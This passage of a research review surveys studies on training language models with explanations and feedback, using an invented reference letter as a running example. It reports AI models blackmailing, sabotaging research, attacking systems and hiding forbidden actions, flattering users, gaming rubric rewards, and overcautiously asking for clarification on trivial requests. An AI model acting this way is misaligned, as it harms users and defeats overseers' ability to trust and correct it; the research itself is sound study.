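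The order of training may matter too. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a commenter suggests that a model should read about its values before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits and decide to act as if it had them. One of the researchers replies that midtraining normally comes first, but that the tests on replacement used models that had already learned to follow instructions, because the researchers wanted to know whether the method could reduce misconduct in finished models.

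#### Reasons or more rules?

Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. The models trained on equal amounts of text about each specification.

Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from specifying more precisely what a rule covers. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing models from misusing a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%, in the same order.

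This modestly supports Askell and colleagues' belief that unexplained rules generalize less well. A subrule for job references might tell a model to mention punctuality if the advertised job has fixed hours. It would handle that case well but be useless when the relevant fact is that an accountant can't drive. An explanation of what a new employer relies on would cover both cases, if the model can work out what follows from it.

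### Knowing a principle and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models on imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the company's constitution, along with stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models with much less safety training than the finished Sonnet 4. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Some narrated a character's reasons and feelings as it set a boundary or dealt with self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this narration mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

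Kutasov and colleagues found that models with more accurate recall of the constitution also blackmailed less. This is some evidence against the possibility that models memorize the constitution without behaving any better. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. Apparently, a model can learn a lot about Claude's values without fully treating them as its own.

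Google DeepMind's later paper *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports trying both kinds of training on Gemini 3 Flash, using documents about the desired traits and conversations that demonstrate them. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote each answer and then refined it in a separate conversation to match the trait more closely, much like step 6 of Anthropic's process. The researchers tested Flash in four kinds of situations that differed from the training. In one, it acted as a therapist while another model played a client trying to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to provoke it into violating a trait.

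The conversations improved behavior on all four tests, with mild to significant gains. The documents helped on most of them. General ability stayed about the same. This is the closest thing to an outside replication of Anthropic's results, though Flash learned from a larger model's answers, and the team didn't measure the effect of the reasons separately. The team considers critique and rewriting the most important stage, recommends saving the best model for it, and suggests that judging an answer may be easier than writing one.

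Google DeepMind also compared imitation with a form of preference training. For each prompt, the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one came from a model that hadn't been asked to show it. Preference training sometimes worked slightly better than imitation, but it was harder to keep stable. Geng and colleagues had found contrast between answers essential when they trained a model on answers from weaker models. Contrast may matter less when the examples are better than what the model would normally write.

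Their early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Some also learned a trait too broadly. To teach "appropriate agency", the researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". The researchers think that too many "if X, then Y" examples can teach a model to do Y always. Training on thousands of comments like the one about Deeks, in which a reviewer suggests asking the manager a question, could easily go wrong in the same way. The data would also need requests where the right response is to write the letter without asking.

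#### A negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives a reason for caution about the documents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. OpenAI then trained all three copies to reason, using math, code and similar questions.

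On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs gave the best answers and the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs gave the worst, as expected. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. In tests as agents, the average scores of the three copies were indistinguishable. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad behavior did better than the one that had read about good behavior. In the conversation tests, both of these copies did at least as well as the copy that had read no documents, so the documents may have worked mainly by drawing attention to the subject. The same explanation could apply to the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who only compared models that had read good stories with models that had read none.

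OpenAI omitted safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This may explain much of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues also found that documents did far less without conversations that put them into practice. When Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the benefit persisted and the models continued to improve. An explanation may therefore need to be supported by later examples, which months of training on math and code may not provide. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about AIs in general and did not discuss a particular model's standards.

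### Do the gains reach beyond the tests?

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues' methods, which Anthropic has used on every production model since Opus 4.5, may have made such incidents rarer, but they clearly haven't solved the problem.

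The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out, and Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that 10,000 good examples generalized poorly and that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior was too narrow. Their experiments also show that some training can do much better. Lindsey's general judgment is less precise than an experiment, but it draws on newer models and on behavior outside a few invented dilemmas. A developer should probably expect a new set of explanations to generalize less well than the advice data did, until tests show otherwise.

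Kutasov and colleagues also caution that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't thought of. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models might respond differently. They can't fully explain why their methods work. They also don't expect explanations to stop a model from learning to cheat when its reinforcement learning rewards it. If a grader always prefers the warmer Deeks letter, a well-reasoned example about what employers need may not counteract that preference.

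Their explanation for the blackmail gives another reason to doubt that the improvement would extend to ordinary answers. They think Sonnet 4 treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the fiction in its pretraining data. In the research sabotage test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on good advice and good stories may have helped largely by changing the model's predictions of how an AI would act in such a plot. A request for a reference letter doesn't resemble that kind of plot, so the change would have little effect on the answer.

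All of these tests also measured how often a model does something wrong, which leaves open whether explanations make acceptable answers better. Researchers could learn more by testing a value that ordinary safety training mostly ignores. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals partly for this reason in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, and wrote a 26-question test of how models reason about it. A model can give an acceptable answer about a farm or a recipe without considering the animals, so researchers can check whether it has learned to care about something new.

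## When does feedback on good answers change only the style?

Training on feedback can change how nearly every answer sounds without changing the model's choices. Reviewers who read answers one at a time can easily miss this stylistic drift, because each answer is still acceptable.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The model used the words in metaphors. A single "little goblin" was harmless and could even be charming, so the increase did not seem especially alarming.

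A reviewer would have had little chance of noticing it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch. A 175% increase would raise that to 2.75 in 1,000, and someone who read 200 of the new answers would still have a 58% chance of seeing no goblins. If they saw one, they would have no reason to fail the answer.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. OpenAI now found that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language and warned against self-seriousness. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in all other ChatGPT responses.

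OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. With a reward unaffected by these words, answers containing them would have scored higher in about half the datasets. The percentage doesn't show how much higher they scored, but reinforcement learning can turn a small advantage into a habit if it recurs often enough.

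The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But as goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as training data helped spread the goblins. Training rewards some playful answers that happen to contain goblins, the model writes more such answers, and developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It did not measure how much of the spread came from this reuse, and some would probably have happened anyway, because the model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy instructions.

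OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

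Written comments could produce the same result. A thousand reviewers, each reading a different answer, may all be right to praise similar lively metaphors. None of them can object that the model has used the same image forty times that day, because each has seen it only once. The stock reassurance that crept into Constitutional AI's answers was a similar habit.

### The update that flattered people

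Mentioning a goblin wastes a few words, but a change in ChatGPT's manner a year earlier did more harm. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

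OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI more or less dismissed the testers' remarks as a matter of taste, but those remarks were the best warning it had. They were too vague to show what was wrong. If a tester had written that the model praised a reckless plan without mentioning its risks, OpenAI could have checked for that problem.

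Users' approval is a poor safeguard against this problem. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, advice that validated people's behavior made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they trusted and preferred the assistants that gave it (described in Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*). Averages can also hide the problem. In an Anthropic analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

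### Rubrics that reward additions

A detailed rubric states what a good answer needs, so it might seem safer than a thumbs-up. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a grading model decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

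With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, many of the gains were false. Early in the medical run, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The grader often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or was just on the right topic. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, the share that all three checkers rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

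But even with the stronger grader, a higher rubric score didn't mean a better answer. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

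Mahmoud and colleagues traced this to the rubrics' criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require avoiding something, such as a false claim, carried 8.6%.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
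| Avoid something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The answers also became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more of the "include" criteria tended to be longer and make more claims, but meeting the "avoid" criteria wasn't associated with either. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They didn't change the balance of the criteria to see whether the problem went away, and they trained each version of the model only once.

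The original model met barely a quarter of the "include" criteria, so it had a lot to add. Comments on answers that already pass could be even more one-sided. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the Deeks letter can still suggest an addition, such as another duty or a warmer closing line, but is much less likely to praise the letter for what it leaves out.

### What AI judges reward

Style biases matter most in close comparisons. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured these biases with pairs of answers that had the same content. In one set, each pair had one answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and one in plain prose. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of value. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the formatted or longer answer, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

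| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting may make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The model judges could also recognize useful length, since all five preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

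Style also affects people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs in which one answer had more of a single feature, such as structure or jargon. Reward models differed from people by about 15% on structure, but by more than 50% on vagueness and on jargon.

Developers have tried to remove the bias toward length and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school math problem. The correct answer was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model favored padding. Several newer ones penalized it so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

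Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

With λ set to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. A developer who checked only length would have missed these changes and considered the correction a success. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the researchers trained the model without the penalty. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedging adds words and already tends to get lower scores from reward models.

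### When style is part of the substance

Sometimes an answer's usefulness depends on how it is written. A warning in the first sentence helps a reader more than the same warning at the end. In a condolence note, tone matters most. Readers use "I'm not sure" to judge how far to rely on what follows, so a developer who removed it as filler would make the answer less honest.

Reward models already give higher scores to confident wording. Fein and colleagues added an opening like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The reward models' accuracy in choosing these answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when stated with doubt.

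One way to draw the line is to count a difference in wording as substance if it leaves the person relying on the answer better informed or better able to act, or gives them something else they came for, such as comfort. Otherwise it is style. For the Deeks letter, a developer could give two versions, one warmer than the other, to different groups of employers and ask what Deeks was responsible for, how well he did it, and what else they would want to know before hiring him. If both groups give equally accurate answers, the difference is style.

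A phrase like "I'm not sure" can be informative or merely stylistic. If a model's answers are right 60% of the time when it uses the phrase and 95% of the time when it doesn't, the phrase helps readers judge which answers to trust. If the answers are right 90% of the time either way, the phrase is only a verbal habit.

Training a model on examples changed only in style can still change the substance of its answers. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When users stated a false belief, the gap grew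 to 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length made little difference. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and math, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. A reviewer who keeps praising the Deeks letter for its kindness may therefore also make the model easier to persuade when another manager wants an undeserved recommendation.

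### Telling style from substance

Suppose a developer trains a model on comments about reference letters and wants to know whether the letters have improved.

#### Match length and format

The developer collects 1,000 requests, has the old and new models answer each one, and asks an AI judge to pick the better letter. The new model wins 61% of the time. But its letters are usually longer, so the developer sorts the pairs by length. The table shows these invented results next to what the developer would see if the new letters really were better.

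| New letter compared with old | Pairs | New model wins: no real gain | New model wins: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 700 | 68% | 76% |
| About the same length | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| Shorter | 100 | 32% | 41% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 61% | 69% |

In the column with no real gain, the new model's advantage vanishes when the letters are the same length. The other rows fit this too. The longer letter wins 68% of the time whichever model wrote it, so the judge is rewarding length alone. Both columns follow the formula

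P(new wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s)),

where s is 1 if the new letter is longer, 0 if the lengths match and −1 if it is shorter. The judge's preference for length is b, which is 0.75 in both columns. The new model's advantage at equal length is a, which is 0 in the first column and 0.4 in the second.

With only 200 matched pairs, the 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so there could still be a small gain. Matching can also hide an improvement that makes letters longer. If the new letters are better because they include a useful question for the manager, most of them will be longer, and the matched pairs will leave them out. The developer should also check what the extra words say. Format is easier to match, because a program can strip out headings and bullet points before the judge sees either letter.

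#### Reword the answers

The developer can also have a third model rewrite both models' letters in the same plain style without adding or removing any facts. If the judge still prefers the new model's letters, the improvement is probably in their content.

Rewriting needs its own check because it can change more than style. Wu and colleagues cite research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which models changed the meaning of people's writing even when asked only to fix the grammar. The developer can ask the same factual questions about each letter before and after rewriting, and discard any pair in which the answers change. This test also discards rewrites that improve clarity, so a developer teaching clear writing should test what readers understand instead.

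#### Change the facts

A model may have learned the right behavior without learning when to use it. To find out, the developer can write requests in pairs that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right action changes. In one request, Deeks was often late. In the other, he was always on time. Asking whether the new job has a fixed start time makes sense only in the first. The useful measure is

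D = P(asks when the fact matters) − P(asks when it doesn't).

Suppose the old model asks a clarifying question in 10% of the cases where lateness matters and 2% of those where it doesn't, so D, the difference between the two rates, is 8 points. After training, the rates are 90% and 85%. A reviewer who saw only the cases where lateness matters would see a large improvement, but D has fallen to 5 points. The model has mostly learned to ask questions whether or not lateness matters, much as Google DeepMind's model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

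Fein and colleagues' test of sycophancy shows that testing reward models only with correct user suggestions can be misleading. They used questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B favored right suggestions 99.6% of the time, more than any other model, but it also favored wrong ones 58% of the time. Skywork-Qwen-8B favored right suggestions slightly less often, at 96%, but wrong ones only 24% of the time. It scored 72 points on the measure D, compared with 41 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

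#### Test actions far from the training data

Tests in unfamiliar settings are stronger evidence if they record what the model does, as in the experiments where advice about other people's dilemmas reduced blackmail. Finding a trained habit in a distant setting is not enough, because style can spread too, as the goblin habit spread from a playful personality to a coding tool. If a model trained on reference letters writes a used-car advertisement in the same warm, measured voice, that shows only that the voice has spread, and the developer still needs to check whether the advertisement mentions the faulty brakes.

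The tests should also use new answers from the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of existing answers can't distinguish a reward model whose bias is gone from one whose bias will reappear in another form, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They recommend using the corrected reward model for some training or selection, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 earlier works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out this kind of shift.

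#### Count words across versions

Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the situation calls for. For each expression, they propose measuring the share of answers that contain it and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary. "Goblin" would score high on both measures in the affected models. "Frog" would score lower on the second, since OpenAI found that most uses of the word were legitimate.

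A developer won't know in advance which words to count. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an easy way to find them by comparing the words a Llama model uses before and after post-training. People already associate many of the words it found with AI writing, and the study concludes that learning from human feedback is the most likely cause of the overuse. To test comments on acceptable answers, the developer can compare two copies of one model, one trained with the comments and one without. The developer should look for suspicious words in one sample and confirm them in another, because some of the thousands of words in any sample will differ in frequency by chance. Longer answers have room for more uses of every word, so the developer should also count uses per thousand words.

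The invented letter for Deeks includes the sentence "I was sorry to lose him", which was true and probably helped him. If that sentence appeared in 4% of letters from the copy trained without comments and 60% from the copy trained with them, each manager would still receive a good letter. But an employer who read fifty of them would soon learn to ignore the sentence, even in letters from managers who meant it.

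## What does a useful comment on an acceptable answer contain?

Reviewers decide what goes into a comment, so they can prevent some false alarms and stylistic drift before training starts. The most direct experiments on the contents of comments mostly used answers with mistakes, but some of their findings about what a comment needs should also apply to acceptable answers.

### Damaging good critiques on purpose

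In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts corrected captions that a model wrote to describe short videos. For each draft, an expert explained in a written critique what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. For example, one draft described a diver bending his legs, and the expert pointed out that they stayed straight throughout the dive. The model then revised the caption, and the expert kept improving the critique until the revision was accurate. A second expert checked the work. This produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and final caption, and the researchers kept 5,000 of them for testing.

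They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can process video, on the rest. To find out what made the critiques useful, they had language models damage them in one way at a time and trained on each damaged set. An inaccurate critique contained one false point, such as "the man is wearing blue, not white" when he was wearing black. An incomplete critique was missing one of its corrections. An unconstructive critique had the fix removed, leaving only the complaint that the man was not wearing white.

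The caption score in the table measures how closely the trained model's wording matches the experts' final captions, out of 100. The last column shows how often the model scored a final caption above the draft it came from. Guessing would get 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Recognized the better caption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, with the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Expert, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
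| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, having seen the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not having seen it | 10.9 | 44.5% |
| None (final captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9% |

When each critique contained one false point, the model's captions were hardly better than with no critiques. Accuracy therefore seems essential, but the experiment can't really rank the three qualities, because they weren't damaged equally and damaging one sometimes damaged another. When a critique consisted of a single correction, removing it would have left nothing, so the researchers replaced it with a statement that the caption was accurate and needed no edits. Some "incomplete" critiques were therefore also inaccurate, because they approved a caption with a known mistake.

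The drafts scored between 3.3 and 4.4 out of 5 on average, depending on what they described, so most critiques had a real error to correct. Some of the false points went into critiques of captions that were already right. Those are the study's closest match to false alarms on acceptable answers, but Cen and colleagues didn't report their results separately. It is also easier to check in a video whether a man is wearing black than to judge whether a reference letter is warm enough.

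#### What the reviewer has to know

Gemini's critiques were more useful when it had seen the video. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) tested the same idea on models that carry out tasks for users. An expert model critiqued their actions, usually with access to the correct actions and the grading criteria, which the trained models never saw. When the expert lacked this information, the trained models' success fell by 7.5% on average. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions with minimal ones made much less difference. A developer should therefore probably put more effort into giving reviewers the facts of each case than into writing them a longer guide.

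The reviewer of the Deeks letter needs at least the manager's full request. Knowing the new job's hours would also help, as long as the comment advises asking about the hours rather than stating them.

#### Vague comments on correct answers

Cen and colleagues also looked at critiques that other researchers had collected. In a set from OpenAI, 47% of the critiques of summaries and 49% of those of answers to questions didn't give enough information to improve the answer. In MM-RLHF, a collection about videos, the figure was 90%. Some of these critiques were about correct answers. One answer correctly named the protagonist of a story as Stephen, and the critique was "Describe him more." Another critique called an answer correct but its analysis minimal, without saying what to analyze.

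Comments like these would mainly teach a model to write more.

#### Pointing to a passage

A comment can be more specific if it identifies the words it is about. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued for this because annotators find it hard to compare long answers that each have several different faults.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose reasons from a list. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it. In comparisons by human judges, a model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained only on annotators' choices between two answers. Under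 the usual Elo formula, the first model would beat the second about 73% of the time, though the margin of error is wide. Annotators took only 9% longer to mark passages and choose between answers than to choose alone.

These results support marking passages, but they don't isolate the effect of marking, because the researchers didn't test the same reasons without the marks. Annotators marked nine disliked passages for every liked one, and nobody rewrote the liked ones. Different annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages, although they might have agreed with each other's marks if asked. Two careful reviewers of the Deeks letter could likewise write different comments and both be right.

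### How similar should the two answers be?

If the model revises the letter in response to a comment, the old and new versions form a preference pair. Some researchers recommend making the two versions in such pairs as similar as possible, while others warn that this similarity can damage a model.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues for training on pairs of similar answers. Two separately written answers can differ in facts, length, tone and layout at once, and training may pick up any of these differences. If only one thing changes, training is less likely to pick up an irrelevant difference.

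In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo improved 32,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. Training on the pairs of original and improved answers raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 points. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answers from scratch, the best gain was 2.45 points. Both figures come from the best of 18 versions saved during each training run, so they overstate the typical gain.

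The revisions were less minimal than the name suggests, sharing on average only 43% of their tokens with the originals. In a published example about a table of restaurants, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number in Paris from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on that pair could learn to count more carefully, or it could learn only to add similar praise.

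#### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied what can go wrong with DPO, the method that trains a model directly on preference pairs. Its loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss depends only on the difference between r_w and r_l. If the preferred letter becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, even though the model is less likely to write either. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse. The paper calls this likelihood displacement.

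In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single question. For OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for how affirmative it is and one for how emphatic, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.5, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1), so training pushes the model toward more affirmative, less emphatic answers. Multiplying each word's numbers by the matching numbers in (0.5, −1) and adding the results gives the change in its score, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −1.75 for "Never". Training has raised "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it has also raised "Yes" relative to both. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the same thing can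 happen when two answers share most of their meaning, because the subtraction removes what they share.

In another experiment, training a model to prefer one good refusal to another made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse such requests. For over 70% of them, both answers in the pair were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. After training, Llama refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%. Choosing between the refusals at random gave similar results.

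#### Do the findings conflict?

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted shared tokens. Razin and colleagues found that likelihood displacement was predicted by how similar the model's internal representations of two answers were, not by the number of edits between them. Two refusals can have nearly identical representations even when they use different words. A revision that corrects a fact may keep most of the wording but still change the representation.

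The training method also matters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues got their 7.65 points with a loss of their own, called APO-zero:

L = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l).

This method rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely and, separately, for making the rejected one less likely. With DPO, the same pairs produced a gain of only 0.55 points. But on a later version of the test, the gains were 5.95 points with this method and 5.05 with DPO, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

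APO-zero helps only if the preferred answer is better than what the model would normally write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs of answers that deserve 8 and 6, making the 8 more likely could lower the model's quality. They therefore offer a second loss, APO-down, which makes both answers less likely but reduces the rejected one's probability more. Comments on acceptable answers can lead to the same problem, because a revised letter that is better than one draft may still be worse than the model's average letter.

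Later studies mostly confirm that similar pairs need special treatment in training. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on their one-passage rewrites, training could break down completely, and APO-down gave their best results. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), whose pairs differed by as little as one noun phrase, used APO-zero to avoid likelihood displacement.

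In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO worked worse on pairs of answers with similar quality scores, whatever their wording, than on pairs with a clear winner. So they used DPO for the clear pairs, then switched to imitating the preferred answer for the closest tenth or so. This raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. But on Arena Hard, which has more difficult requests, the rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Treating more of the pairs as close also made results worse, so imitation is at best a partial solution.

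These results suggest that a revision of the Deeks letter should change only what the comment is about, and that the developer should check during training that the revised letters become more likely. If the choice between the two letters is only a matter of taste, the developer should probably not pair them.

### Six comments on one letter

The letter for Deeks praises his work and leaves out that he was often late. The six comments below are all by reviewers who would pass the letter.

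> A lovely letter. Warm, professional and well judged.

The model could learn little from this except that the letter passed, because the same praise would fit almost any good letter. "Well judged" is almost useful, but the reviewer doesn't say which judgment they mean. If developers reward letters that get such praise, they may also reward any phrase that happens to be common in them.

> Change "I am glad to recommend him" to "I recommend him without hesitation."

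Many people would find the second version stronger, and a model could pick it up as a verbal tic. It is also less honest here, because the manager did hesitate. A reviewer should check that new wording is still true before suggesting it.

> The letter never says how long he worked there. Add his start and end dates.

The letter says that Deeks worked there for four years, so the first sentence is false. The second is more dangerous because the manager never gave any dates, so a model that tried to follow the advice would have to ask for them or make them up. If it made them up and a grader preferred the more detailed letter, the model would learn to invent facts because of a mistaken criticism of an honest letter.

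> The letter contains praise only for what the manager saw. It leaves out his lateness, but nothing in it states or implies that he is punctual.

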